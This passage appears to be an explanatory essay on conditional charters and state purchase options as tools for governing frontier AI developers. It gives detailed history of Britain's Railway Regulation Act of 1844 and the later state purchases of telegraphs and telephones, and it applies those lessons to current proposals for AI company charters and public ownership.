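# Conditional charters and state purchase options as tools for governing frontier AI developers

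## What a conditional charter and a state purchase option are

A conditional charter is a grant from the state that lets a company exist or operate only while it keeps stated terms. A state purchase option gives the state the right, but not the duty, to buy a company or its works at a time and under a pricing rule set in advance. British and American legislatures long used conditional charters to draw private money into roads, bridges, canals and railways, and the British Railway Regulation Act of 1844 added a purchase option for new railways. In 2026, American politicians and writers were proposing charters and various forms of public ownership for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

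A licence is narrower than a charter. It is official permission for an existing person or company to carry on an activity, and an authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. A concession is a right to build and run a public work, such as a toll road or a waterworks, for a fixed number of years. The terms overlap in practice, and a document with "charter" in its title may function as a licence.

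### Why early companies needed the legislature

In eighteenth-century England, merchants who wanted to dig a canal needed a royal charter or a private Act of Parliament (one that applies to a particular person or body) to form a joint-stock company, which raises its capital by selling shares. They also needed land. According to Tring Local History's *The Grand Junction Canal*, promoters without an Act needed the consent of every owner along the route. An Act let them compel a sale, with compensation, and set out an arbitration procedure for price disputes. Charging tolls required the same authority. Bogart (2007), in *Political Institutions and the Emergence of Regulatory Commitment in England*, found that Acts and Crown patents were the only legal means of obtaining a right of way and the power to collect tolls on a road or river.

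American states adopted the method. According to Lamoreaux and Novak (2017), in *Corporations and American Democracy*, voters disliked taxes after the Revolution, so many states provided public works by incorporating private citizens to build them. Turnpike, bridge and canal charters typically granted a monopoly right to levy tolls and eminent domain, the power to take land for public use. Incorporation also attracted businesses that needed no land. Its benefits, according to Wright (2009) in *Rise of the Corporation Nation*, included limited liability, which caps a shareholder's loss at the sum invested, and perpetual succession, which lets the company outlive its members. Both helped companies raise large sums for long periods. Legislatures granted each charter by a separate statute, and by 1860 they had created some 20,000 corporations this way.

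Promoters went to great trouble and expense to get such powers. The Great Western Railway's first Bill failed after a committee contest of 57 days. The second passed after another 40 days, at a cost of £90,000 in legal fees and parliamentary expenses, according to Tring Local History. Because promoters wanted these powers so much, Parliament could set terms, and it set more of them over time. The Surrey Iron Railway's Act of 1801 had 95 sections, while the Lancaster and Carlisle Railway's Act of 1844 had 381.

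Legislatures never had complete control, though. Wright describes American entrepreneurs who took their business to a more pliable state, or who did without a charter and bound their shareholders and creditors by private contract. The Bank of New York did the latter for about seven years. States then banned unincorporated bodies from commercial banking, or at least from issuing banknotes. This changed a bank's charter from a useful privilege into a requirement for doing business, which is much closer to a modern licence.

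General incorporation laws, which spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, let anyone who met the statutory requirements form a corporation without having to petition the state. Early laws still carried many restrictions, as Lamoreaux and Novak stress, and governments later turned to commissions and taxes to control big companies. The older exchange of special powers for special duties survived mainly where a company still needed something from the state. In *Railways as Patient Capital*, Lewis and Offer (2021) call what such a company holds a "franchise", meaning a long-lasting revenue with pricing power and some shelter from competition, like that of water and electricity networks. They trace the state's role in these industries partly to the need to compel property owners to let networks cross their land, and partly to a growing belief that everyone was entitled to the service.

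### The five parts of the bargain

The Massachusetts legislature made a simple version of the bargain in March 1785, when it incorporated the Proprietors of the Charles River Bridge. According to House of Russell's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*, the company could build a bridge where the ferry between Boston and Charlestown then ran, and could collect certain tolls for forty years from the opening. During those years it had to pay Harvard College £200 annually. These terms included four of the bargain's five parts (a grant, an operating condition, rate control and a term) but not the fifth, a purchase option.

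The grant is whatever the company gets from the state and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as legal existence, the power to take land, the right to charge tolls, or protection from rivals. The rest of the bargain depends on it, because a company has little reason to accept duties in exchange for something it can get without them.

Operating conditions are the duties that come with the grant. They may concern safety, service or, as at Charlestown, a payment to a third party. The World Bank's *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects* summarises the general conditions in French concession law. The operator must keep the service running, treat all customers equally and adapt the service as needs change. In return, it is protected against new concessions that would damage its rights. When a legislature writes conditions for one company at a time, they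 may be inconsistent from one company to the next. According to UK Parliament's *Canal Acts*, Parliament never required British canals to be consistent, and differences in width prevented them from operating as a network.

Rate control is a power to limit what a company charges or what it earns. Under a ceiling on prices, the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs. Under a ceiling on returns it does not, so, as Lewis and Offer put it, the company has no incentive to cut costs or corners. A limit may also cover only part of what a customer pays. Canal Acts generally governed the toll for using the waterway, but not the separate charge a merchant paid the carrier.

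The term is the length of the grant, and renewal is the state's chance to revise the bargain or end it. English turnpike trusts, the bodies that ran toll roads, usually had terms of 21 years. The World Bank gives 25 to 30 years as typical for a modern concession, long enough for the company to recover its main investments. When a concession ends, the works, including assets the company bought itself, revert to the public authority. A shorter term gives the state more opportunities to change the conditions but investors less time to earn their money back, however the charter is drafted.

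The purchase option lets the state buy a company or its works before the grant runs out. It must set a date or period for the purchase and a rule for the price. The price may be a multiple of annual profit, known as years' purchase (25 years' purchase is 25 times annual profit). Or it may be the value of the physical works alone, which is usually much less for a very profitable company.

Investors accept such a bargain only if they expect the state to keep its side. Bogart found that the Crown or Parliament voided or reduced the rights of at least 33 per cent of the pre-1689 bodies that held rights over English roads and rivers. For later bodies the share was around 13 per cent, and only those that had neglected their road or river lost their rights entirely. Parliament passed 260 turnpike Acts between 1663 and 1749, all but two of them after 1689. Growing trade may explain some of that increase,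 but the timing fits Bogart's explanation that the Glorious Revolution left Parliament as the sole authority over these rights and made them safe enough to invest in.

### How a purchase option differs from other kinds of control

A house lease with a right to buy works on the same principle. Suppose a tenant rents a house for five years and pays the owner $5,000 for the right to buy it for $300,000 at any time during the lease. If the house rises in value to $360,000, the tenant can still buy it for $300,000. If it falls to $250,000, the tenant can decline to buy and lose only the fee. The owner cannot sell to anyone else during those five years. The People's Law Library, a guide to Maryland law, notes that the tenant remains only a tenant until the purchase. The right is worth nothing to a tenant who cannot raise the money before the right expires.

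A state gives the grant, rather than a fee, in exchange for its option. Unlike a tenant, it also makes the law, which is the more awkward difference. A government could lower a company's profit through taxes or rate control and then buy the company at a multiple of that lower profit. Investors will see that possibility, and the price rule has to address it.

Expropriation requires no earlier agreement. The government takes the property when it chooses, and the owner's protection is whatever compensation the law provides. The US Constitution requires just compensation, and courts set the amount if the parties cannot agree. Some advocates of public control would pay almost nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants to seize the AI companies and send their owners off with "$20 and bus fare". Under a purchase option, the owners knew the date and the price rule when they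 accepted the grant. There is less difference between the two if a legislature imposes an option on existing companies and gives them nothing in return.

Ordinary regulation doesn't change ownership. A law requiring every AI company to test its models before release binds a company for as long as it develops AI, but gives the state no claim on the models or the profits.

Finally, a state can buy shares at the market price, as any investor does. This requires a willing seller but no charter. The price will reflect what investors expect the company to earn in future, and a small holding brings no control. An option with a fixed price formula may turn out cheaper or more expensive than the market, and if it is more expensive, the state can leave it unused.

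### Frontier AI developers and the debate about controlling them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

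Lawmakers need a test that a court can apply, and they have tried computing power and revenue. California's 2025 statute SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that a federal draft bill of June 2026 also has a $500 million threshold.

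The computing test is already becoming a less reliable way to identify frontier developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained even one larger model still meets the California definition, but a newcomer with efficient methods might reach the frontier without meeting it.

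Governments are debating control of frontier AI companies because the models now matter for national security and nobody has settled who decides how they are used. In early 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, which had put its Claude models into classified government systems but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at offensive cyber operations, and the government for a time restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts these disputes and treats authority over release as the main issue and formal seizure as a last resort, beyond reporting duties and conditional permission. The pace of development adds to the pressure for government control, since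 developers increasingly use AI to build its next version, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges.

Proposals differ on how much control the government should have over AI companies. The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) proposes requiring every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and suggests running AI like a public electricity or water utility, with local or regional ownership. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological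 revolution has brought calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth, and that the country should reject the current calls too.

Of the five parts of the old bargain, the grant is the most doubtful fit for AI companies. They can incorporate without a private Act, and they don't need a right of way across a neighbour's field to train a model. The Cairo Review lists some things developers do want from government, including chips, power, permits and procurement contracts. A legislature could attach conditions to those, or it could forbid AI development without a charter, as American states did with banking. The other parts are difficult for different reasons. A bridge can carry traffic for forty years, whereas a model may fall behind its rivals within months and a thief can copy its weights. A term long enough to pay off a canal, or a purchase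 price that assumes steady yearly profits, may therefore not suit a model.

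## How the British Railway Regulation Act of 1844 worked

The Railway Regulation Act became law on 9 August 1844. William Gladstone took it through Parliament as President of the Board of Trade, the department that dealt with railways. The Act covered railways that Parliament authorised from that session onwards. After a line's first 21 years, the Treasury could buy it for the state or, if it was very profitable, cut its fares. No government ever used either power. The Act also gave poorer passengers, the Post Office, the army and the police rights to use the trains, and these took effect much sooner.

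### The power to cut fares and the power to buy

Section 1 of the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the Treasury to intervene on a line's fares after 21 years if its profits were high enough. The line's divisible profits (those available to pay out to shareholders) had to have averaged at least 10 per cent of its paid-up capital (the money shareholders had put in) over the previous three years. The 21 years ran from the 1 January after Parliament passed the line's own Act, so the Treasury could not use this power on any line before January 1866.

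After three months' notice, the Treasury could set a new scale of fares and charges. It had to choose a scale that would probably bring profits down to 10 per cent if traffic stayed the same. In exchange, it had to guarantee the company that 10 per cent by making up any shortfall each year. The new fares and the guarantee stayed in place for another 21 years unless the company agreed to a change.

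Section 2 gave the Treasury an option to buy any new line after the same 21 years, "whatever may be the rate of divisible profits", for 25 times its average annual profit over the previous three years. If that average was below 10 per cent and the company thought the price too low for a line with its prospects, it could demand arbitration. The arbitrator could raise the price but not reduce it. *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) describes the purchase power as limited to companies earning more than 10 per cent, but the Act applies that threshold only to the fare cuts and the right to arbitration.

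Parliament paired the power to lower fares with an option to buy because a company nearing its three test years could spend more, report a profit just under 10 per cent and keep its fares. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, Lord Seymour, who had sat on the committee behind the bill, raised this problem in the Commons and said he knew of no remedy except an option to buy. Hansard also records Henry Labouchere, a former President of the Board of Trade, explaining that a company that held its profits down would lower its own purchase price. The right to arbitration weakened this threat, although a company using it would have had to argue that its recent profits understated its value.

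Sections 3 to 5 restricted the powers further. Section 3 exempted every railway authorised before the 1844 session. A branch or extension of less than five miles did not count as a new railway. If the Treasury wanted to buy a longer branch, the owners of the railway it belonged to could insist that the state buy the whole railway.

Under section 4, the Treasury could not give notice until Parliament had passed another Act providing the money and laying down how to use the power. The Treasury also had to warn the company three months before asking Parliament for that Act. Parliament could pass a purchase Act at any time even without this option, but Gladstone argued that the older railways showed the problem with doing so. Parliament had granted their powers without conditions, so if it now wanted to buy them or cut their fares, it would have to accept whatever terms the companies dictated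 or break faith with investors. Under the 1844 Act, investors in new lines knew the terms before they put in their money.

Section 5 required companies to keep proper accounts for the three years before the state could revise a railway's charges or buy it. Companies had to send the Treasury a summary every half-year, certified by at least two directors, and the Treasury could send someone to inspect the books. The section did not specify how to separate running costs from capital spending, which mattered a great deal twenty years later.

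### What the state would have paid

Take a line with £1,000,000 of paid-up capital.

| Average profit rate | Annual profit | Price at 25 years' purchase | Could the company ask for more? | Could the Treasury cut fares instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | £40,000 | £1,000,000 | Yes | No |
| 6 per cent | £60,000 | £1,500,000 | Yes | No |
| 12 per cent | £120,000 | £3,000,000 | No | Yes |

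If a railway earned 4 per cent a year on its capital, the shareholders would get back what they had put in, plus anything an arbitrator added. At 12 per cent, they would get three times what they had put in. The formula therefore paid shareholders again for past monopoly profits, at 25 times their yearly amount, rather than recovering any of them. Later legislatures tried other price rules partly for that reason.

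With the 12 per cent line, the Treasury could cut fares instead of buying. It would aim to reduce the annual profit from £120,000 to £100,000. If the line spent half its receipts on running costs, as Irish railways did in the 1860s, its receipts would be £240,000 and fares would be cut by one-twelfth. A fare of 3d. a mile, the usual legal maximum, would fall to 2¾d. Gladstone told the Commons that Belgian fares were perhaps not much more than a third of British ones, so a cut of this size would have closed little of the gap.

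The guarantee also divided the risk unevenly. If a slump reduced the line's profit to £80,000, the Treasury would owe the company £20,000 for that year. If cheaper fares attracted enough passengers to bring profit back to £120,000, the company could keep the increase, because the Treasury needed its consent to revise the fares again within 21 years.

The Act also protected shareholders by barring the Treasury from buying a line while revised fares were in force, unless the company agreed. Without this rule, the Treasury could have used revised fares to cut the line's profit from 12 to 10 per cent, waited three years and then bought the line for £2,500,000 instead of £3,000,000. The rule did not protect shareholders from a new tax or from Parliament authorising a competing line.

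A price of 25 years' purchase gives the buyer a return of 4 per cent, because each £25 paid brings in £1 a year. The return is the same at every level of profit, as long as the profit lasts. The state would gain if it could borrow for less than 4 per cent. In 1865, shortly before the first lines became eligible for purchase, an Irish MP named Scully put the government's borrowing cost at 3¼ per cent, according to Hansard. Gladstone, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought it was close to 3½ per cent and would probably exceed that for a new loan of £8,000,000 or £9,000,000.

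Borrowing the £1,500,000 needed to buy the 6 per cent line at 3½ per cent interest would cost £52,500 a year. The line earned £60,000 a year, leaving a surplus of £7,500. A fall of one-eighth in its profits would eliminate that surplus.

Scully applied the same reasoning to all the railways of Ireland. He put their annual profits at about £800,000 and the price at £20,000,000. He expected the state to pay no more than £640,000 a year in interest, leaving a gain of £160,000. At Gladstone's rate, the interest would have been £700,000 and the gain £100,000, which arbitration might have reduced further. But the state would be buying the lines to lower their fares. William Monsell, the MP who had opened the debate, expected lower fares to cost the Treasury £200,000 to £300,000 in the first year, an estimate Gladstone thought very optimistic. On these figures, the state would have lost money at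 first unless a single management could run the lines much more cheaply. Supporters hoped it would save up to £200,000 a year.

### Cheap trains, mail, troops and telegraphs

The Act's service duties applied to more companies than its purchase option did. They covered every passenger railway company that Parliament created from 1844 onwards and any older company that came back to Parliament for new or wider powers. Expanding companies regularly needed such powers, so most could not avoid the duties for long.

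The companies' best-known duty was to run at least one cheap train each way along each of their lines every weekday, except Christmas Day and Good Friday in England and Ireland. Third-class places on this train could cost no more than a penny a mile. It had to stop at every passenger station if required and average at least 12 miles an hour, including stops. Its carriages needed seats and protection from the weather that satisfied the Board of Trade. Passengers could take 56 pounds of luggage free, and children under three travelled free while those under twelve paid half fare. A company that ran Sunday trains had to offer the same fare on the one that stopped at the most stations.

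These conditions addressed complaints about third-class travel. One MP, Wallace, told the Commons that the Liverpool and Manchester Railway ran no third-class train, so working people paid 2d. a mile. He said the Birmingham and Gloucester gave its third-class passengers no seats and banned luggage from their carriages in case they sat on it. Entwistle, who spoke for some of the companies, objected that decent carriages at a penny a mile would draw passengers away from second class, where they paid far more.

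In return, the Act exempted the companies from tax on receipts from these cheap fares. The select committee that prepared the ground for the Act had wanted the tax limited to half the normal rate, according to The Peel Web's *The Select Committee of 1844 on Railways*. The Board of Trade could accept other arrangements in place of the required speed, seats or shelter if it thought them better for passengers, but it could not let a company charge more than a penny a mile. Companies that refused to run the trains faced a penalty of up to £20 a day.

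The remaining duties served the state. The Postmaster General could require companies to carry mail at up to 27 miles an hour, provided the railway inspector certified the speed as safe. Companies had to carry soldiers and police on duty for a penny a mile, and officers in first class for twopence. They also had to let the government put up telegraph lines beside their tracks for a reasonable payment. If a company's own telegraph was not purely for railway or government use, the company had to accept messages from everyone "without favour or preference". Telegraphs stayed in private hands under this duty until the state bought out the telegraph companies between 1868 and 1870.

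If a company broke its own Act or the general railway laws, the Board of Trade could refer the case to the attorney general, who could sue for penalties or seek a court order to stop the company exceeding its powers. None of this depended on profits, a 21-year wait or a further Act of Parliament.

### How Parliament came to pass the Act

The MP James Morrison had made the case for reserving such powers eight years earlier. In May 1836, he told the Commons that every railway Act created something close to a monopoly, because the first company to link two towns would take the best route. If a rival appeared, the company could cut its charges until the rival gave up and then raise them again. Bailey calls this a classic description of predatory pricing.

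Morrison also thought it absurd to set permanent maximum charges at the start. Most of a railway's costs were fixed, so profits would rise as traffic grew, and better engines would reduce costs. He wanted every new Act to let Parliament revise the charges periodically, as it already did every 21 years with turnpike roads. He rejected a limit on dividends, since a company could distribute profits under other names or waste money on its works. Parliament adopted none of this at the time.

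Parliament had been relying on a different safeguard. Early railway Acts let other carriers run their own engines on a company's track for a toll, much as anyone could drive a coach along a turnpike. A select committee concluded in 1839 that this could not work, because a rival with the right to use the track still had no water for its engines and no station for its passengers, and because safety required one management for the whole line.

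William Galt wanted to go much further. In an anonymous 1843 pamphlet, *Railway Reform*, he argued that the state should buy the railways and run them like the Post Office. He documented how 26 English lines had charged different customers different prices in 1842. He also cited a trial of lower rates on one line to argue that railways could cut their charges by two-thirds without losing money, because lower fares would attract many more passengers and each extra passenger cost little to carry. He thought the state could afford to buy the railways because many lines were earning less than a competitive return. His case was weakest on how many more passengers lower fares would attract. Galt himself told an inquiry in 1865 that Parliament needed a proper trial on a couple of lines before it could legislate.

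By early 1844 Parliament was considering enough railway bills to expand the network by half, from about 2,000 miles to over 3,000. Gladstone had noticed that mergers between companies tended to raise fares, and he asked for a select committee. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, had doubts. He distinguished sharply between companies asking for powers for the first time and those that had already invested, trusting Parliament. He also thought the threat of competition was a better control on companies than "minute interference with their gains".

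The committee was not hostile to the railways. Wallace objected in Hansard that Gladstone's list of proposed members included five railway directors, and Gladstone later withdrew two of the names. Gladstone first offered the committee a general bargain in which both old and new companies would exchange concessions with the government, but he dropped it when no agreement could be reached. The committee then considered only future lines and proposed, by six votes to four, that after 15 years the government should be able to buy a line, or cut its fares if profits had reached a set percentage. Gladstone said the split was over whether to add fare revision to the power of purchase, and that one of the four who voted no had also wanted a power to buy existing railways.

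Gladstone presented his bill on 20 June, and the railway companies quickly organised against it. A deputation representing £50,000,000 of capital asked Peel to postpone it, and 29 companies signed a paper condemning almost every part of it. At the second reading on 8 July, an MP named Gisborne tried to have the House move on to other business, which The Spectator's *News of the Week* thought looked like an evasion. Peel now backed the bill firmly. Parliament had received sixty applications for railway bills that session and expected about as many in the next, and he argued that this was the time to set conditions.

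John Bright, one of the bill's opponents, feared that it would let ministers hand out railway jobs. The London and Birmingham Railway alone employed between 1,500 and 2,000 people, and a government that controlled those jobs could influence elections in every town along the line. He also thought the fare rule would discourage innovation. A friend of his had invented a longer-lasting railway wheel, but a company earning nearly 10 per cent would have no reason to adopt it if the savings only triggered a cut in fares. The bill allowed fares to be revised again after seven years, which Bright thought too soon for a company to profit from improvements.

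Others feared that the state would buy a weak line and use public money to undercut its neighbours. Gladstone replied that the state could do nothing without a vote in Parliament, where the railways were very strong. He said he would vote against the bill if it let ministers buy lines at their discretion.

The two sides also disagreed about how the bill would affect investors. Gladstone noted that Great Western shares had risen from 110 to 123 between April and the end of June, after the committee had published its plan, and that promoters had since formed at least fifteen new companies. One of his critics, Colquhoun, answered that the Great Western had gained from the defeat of a rival line's bill and that Caledonian shares had fallen over the same period. He was right that a few share prices could not show how investors had reacted to the plan. The new companies are somewhat better evidence,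 since the bill would apply to them. The promoters of one Irish line were advertising a return of 9 per cent, which was below the level at which the fare power applied.

The House voted 173 to 53 against adjourning the debate, but the Act was weaker than the bill. The waiting period rose from 15 years to 21 and the notice from one month to three. The gap between fare revisions rose from seven years to 21, which met Bright's objection about the wheel. The Treasury replaced the Board of Trade as the purchaser. The Commons struck out a clause that would have given coach operators free access to station yards. Section 4 put into law Gladstone's promise in debate that Parliament had not yet decided whether buying railways was a good idea.

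### Why no government used the powers

The fare power failed because few railways were profitable enough to trigger it. Bright had warned of this during the debates, when by his figures only four of the country's seventy railways paid 10 per cent and 59 paid 4 per cent or less. By 1865 railways as a whole were yielding about 4 per cent, according to Bailey. Morrison had complained in 1848 that a 10 per cent threshold risked permanently guaranteeing shareholders an enormous dividend. The threshold was so high that this guarantee never took effect, and the fare power gave no protection to passengers on a line earning 6 or 8 per cent.

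The purchase option, by contrast, applied at any level of profit. At a 4 per cent return, the formula price was about what shareholders had originally invested. In February 1865 Gladstone privately favoured buying the railways and leasing them out for short periods on strict conditions, and he persuaded the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, to set up a Royal Commission. He was more careful in public. When Scully asked whether the government would act under the 1844 Act, Gladstone replied, according to Hansard, that it would bring in no bill that session and would first find out the economic facts.

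Ireland was the obvious place to start because Parliament had authorised most of its railways after 1843, so the option covered them, and their total capital was only £22,500,000. Monsell asked the Commission to look at Ireland first. He complained that many Irish goods rates were well above English ones and that three separate companies shared the 113 miles between Dublin and Belfast. Cattle walked to market because their owners could not afford the train. Gladstone's reply, recorded in Hansard, was sympathetic but set limits. He said that the government should never run a railway itself, even briefly, and that any scheme should include the older lines and not force reluctant shareholders to sell. He still valued the Act for establishing Parliament's right to intervene, but he had given up the power to compel a sale, which is the main thing a purchase option provides.

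The Royal Commission sat from 1865 to 1867 under the Duke of Devonshire. Galt told it that the 1844 powers were unworkable, because the state could not compulsorily buy railway property worth four or five hundred million pounds. He still wanted public ownership but no longer public management, and proposed that the state lease the lines to companies that would charge fixed fares. Edwin Chadwick, a social reformer and former government official, also favoured leasing. He had long argued for what he called competition "for the field", in which companies bid for the right to run a whole service for a fixed period. Sir Rowland Hill, the founder of the penny post, asked him whether bidders might compete by offering the largest reduction in charges, and Chadwick agreed. They argued that if the state bought the railways, a single owner could end the duplication of lines and make companies compete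 over fares before receiving a monopoly, while the public could still choose between them.

According to Hansard, the Commission delivered its report on 7 May 1867. The report found that the purchase provisions could not be put into effect. One reason, in Bailey's account, was that many lines included sections that Parliament had authorised before 1844. The state had no option to buy those sections, and the rest of the line would have been of little use without them.

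The other reason was that the accounts were incomplete and companies had drawn them up on different principles. Bailey says this made it impossible to tell which companies earned more than 10 per cent. It was just as damaging to a purchase at any lower rate of profit, because the price depended on the profit. If a company moved £10,000 of yearly repairs from running costs to capital spending, its annual profit would rise by £10,000 and its purchase price by £250,000. A House of Lords committee had warned in 1849 that companies often failed to separate the two kinds of spending clearly, and that no two sets of railway accounts were comparable. It recommended a common accounting rule and independent audits, but nobody acted on this. The companies had technically broken the law by 1867, but the Commission showed no interest in prosecuting them.

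Parliament could have dealt with both problems in the new Act that section 4 required before any purchase, by imposing proper accounts and offering terms to the older lines. The stronger obstacle was political. Bailey attributes the failure to the Victorian belief in the rights of private property and to the railway companies' influence in Parliament. The cost of a national purchase, the fear of patronage and Gladstone's own dislike of compulsion also suggest a political explanation. Bailey suggests that the Act might have worked if Parliament had passed it twenty years earlier, before anyone had laid a mile of track. No lines would then have been exempt, but the reluctance to buy would have remained, and the 10 per cent threshold would still have put most railways beyond the power to revise fares.

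The report dismayed Irish supporters of state purchase, one of whom complained in Hansard's *Irish railways question* that the Commission had ignored the evidence before it. The government appointed another committee in 1867 to examine the Irish railways, but its terms of reference expressly excluded state purchase, as a minister confirmed in Hansard in 1888. Also in 1888, a Glasgow MP named Watt put down a motion, printed in Hansard's *Government control of rail ways*, for a new inquiry into buying the country's railways under the 1844 Act. The purchase option was still law, but Parliament had not passed the second Act that the Treasury needed to use it.

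## What happened when states used their purchase options and when they did not

Britain never used its 1844 option to buy a railway, but it bought its inland telegraphs in 1870 and most of its telephones at the end of 1911. Switzerland began taking over its main railways in 1901, and Japan bought 17 railway companies under an Act of 1906. The United States never used its option to buy telegraphs, and Massachusetts never used its option to buy railroads. Only the telephone and Swiss purchases relied on rights that the state had reserved. For the British telegraphs and the Japanese railways, legislators passed a new law with a new price rule.

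| Business | Source of the right to buy | Price rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraphs | New Act of 1868 | 20 years' purchase of one year's net profit | Bought in 1870 |
| National Telephone Company | Licence ending in 1911, with agreements of 1901 and 1905 | Value of the plant in place | Bought at the end of 1911 |
| Swiss main railways | Concessions, plus an Act that voters approved in 1898 | Usually 25 times average annual profit | Bought between 1901 and 1909 |
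| Japanese railways | New Act of 1906 | 20 times annual profit | 17 companies bought |
| American telegraphs | Post Roads Act of 1866 | Valuation by five appraisers | Never used |
| Massachusetts railroads | Charters from the 1830s | Capital paid in, plus profit of 10 per cent a year | Never used |

### The British telegraphs

In the 1860s Britain's Chambers of Commerce and most of its newspapers wanted the Post Office to take over the telegraphs. They complained that the private companies charged too much, made mistakes and left many towns without a telegraph office. The state had no option to buy the companies, so it needed a new Act. With an election coming in 1868, ministers wanted one quickly.

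*The British State Telegraphs* (1907), by Hugo Meyer, an American economist who opposed state ownership, describes how the government and the telegraph companies bargained over the price. The government first offered to repay what the companies had invested, about £2,300,000, plus extra sums for future growth and for the compulsory sale. The companies refused, citing the 1844 Act, which promised railways 25 times their annual profits. They also refused the highest recent share price plus an allowance for future profits. They then accepted 20 times their net profits for the year ending 30 June 1868.

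Investors had valued the largest telegraph company, the Electric and International, at no more than 14 times its annual dividends. Its owners received about £2,940,000 for a company with £1,240,000 of capital. The unused 1844 formula had helped telegraph shareholders argue for a higher price.

The price was less generous than it looks, because profits were growing fast. According to Hansard, Lord Hartington, the Postmaster General, told the Commons in July 1869 that if the companies' trade grew by 10 per cent a year, the price would equal only 17½ times annual profits by the end of 1869, when the state expected to take over.

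Basing the price on a single year also gave the companies a reason to neglect their wires, since every £1 they saved on repairs that year added £20 to the price. They had cut maintenance and stopped expanding after 1866, when the debate about nationalisation began, which accounts for part of the rise in their profits. According to Meyer, the Post Office later spent more than £500,000 repairing equipment that had deteriorated in 1868 and 1869.

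UK Parliament's *The Telegraph Act, 1868* also let sellers force the state to buy them. The Postmaster General had to buy any of the three main companies that asked him to. Once he had bought one telegraph business, any other company with its own Act or royal charter had twelve months to make him buy it too, at a price set by arbitration if necessary.

The expected cost rose repeatedly. Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official behind the scheme, estimated it at £2,400,000 in July 1866. Another official raised the estimate to £3,000,000 in February 1868, and that July Scudamore gave a select committee a figure of £6,000,000. An MP named Leeman listed these estimates in a speech that *Den norsk-skotske Kabel*, a history of a cable between Norway and Scotland, reprints from The Times. In 1869 Hartington estimated £6,750,000, which was still too low by a third.

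| Item | Hartington's estimate, July 1869 | Eventual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies | £5,715,000 | About £5,850,000 |
| Railway companies | £700,000 | £2,000,000 to £2,200,000 |
| Extensions, repairs and setting-up costs | £300,000 | About £2,200,000 |
| Total, including a small margin in the estimate | £6,750,000 | Just over £10,000,000 |

The eventual costs come from Meyer, who found no official total for the railway companies and inferred the range from later testimony. The payments to the telegraph companies, which followed a fixed formula, were close to the estimate. Nearly all the overrun came from the two items that had no formula or only a partial one.

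The railway companies had a claim because most telegraph lines ran along their tracks, under leases with an average of nearly 24 years left. When a lease ended, the railway could demand a higher rent or run a telegraph business itself. Scudamore admitted he had not known the terms of these leases when the Commons gave the bill its second reading. George Goschen, an MP and banker, warned that the state would pay the telegraph companies for 20 years of profits and then pay the railways perhaps half that amount on top. The state eventually paid the railways a little over a third of what it paid the telegraph companies.

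Under the Act, the railways could claim compensation of 20 times their own yearly receipts from public telegrams, plus 20 times the likely yearly increase in those receipts. They could also claim for lost rents, for the right to let other telegraph companies use their land, and for their interest in the business once the leases ended. The arbitrator had to take into account that the sale was compulsory. The Post Office did not settle the last of these claims until 1879.

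The extensions cost more mainly because Scudamore had assumed each new office would need three-quarters of a mile of line, when each needed about three miles. In 1867 the economist William Stanley Jevons had estimated the cost of improvements and extensions at £2,500,000, which was much closer to the actual figure.

Customers did get a wider service. Hartington promised to serve 3,776 places instead of 1,882, at a uniform price of a shilling for twenty words. By 1878 the Post Office had 3,761 telegraph offices, but many were in the same large towns, so it served fewer places than he had promised.

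Hartington had also expected a yearly surplus of £44,000 to £78,000 after interest. But in Hansard (1929), the Postmaster General estimated that the telegraphs had lost about £21,800,000 between 1870 and 1912, and said they had last made a surplus in 1871. Meyer says they still covered their interest as late as 1880–81. The difference may come from the accounts, which the Post Office did not keep on a commercial basis until 1912.

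Interest made up about £12,500,000 of the estimated loss. The other £9,300,000 would have remained even if the state had got the telegraphs for nothing, so the purchase price was not the only cause of the failure. Herbert Samuel, the Postmaster General in 1911, blamed cheap rates for newspapers, unprofitable rural offices, the sixpenny telegram that the Commons had forced on the Post Office, and competition from the telephone. Meyer added wage increases that MPs granted under pressure from Post Office employees. Samuel was defending his department and Meyer was arguing against public ownership, but both held Parliament responsible for unprofitably low charges.

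### The National Telephone Company

The telegraph purchase also gave the state control over the telephone, which had not yet been invented. An Act of 1869 gave the Post Office a monopoly of telegraphy, and the courts later ruled that this monopoly covered telephones. Telephone companies therefore needed a licence from the Postmaster General and had to pay him a royalty, as Samuel said in Hansard (1911). By 1889 mergers had left the National Telephone Company with nearly all the business. Except in two towns, its licence ran only until 31 December 1911.

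The licence included a purchase option. In March 1904 Lord Stanley, then Postmaster General, confirmed that he could buy the business at the end of that year by giving six months' notice, with an arbitrator setting the price if the two sides disagreed (Hansard, 1904). He did not use the option. *Parliament Nationalizes the British Telephone System* (Larson, 2023) gives cost as one of the arguments against buying before the licence ran out. The company still had seven years left on its licence, and an arbitrator might have made the state pay for the future profits from those years.

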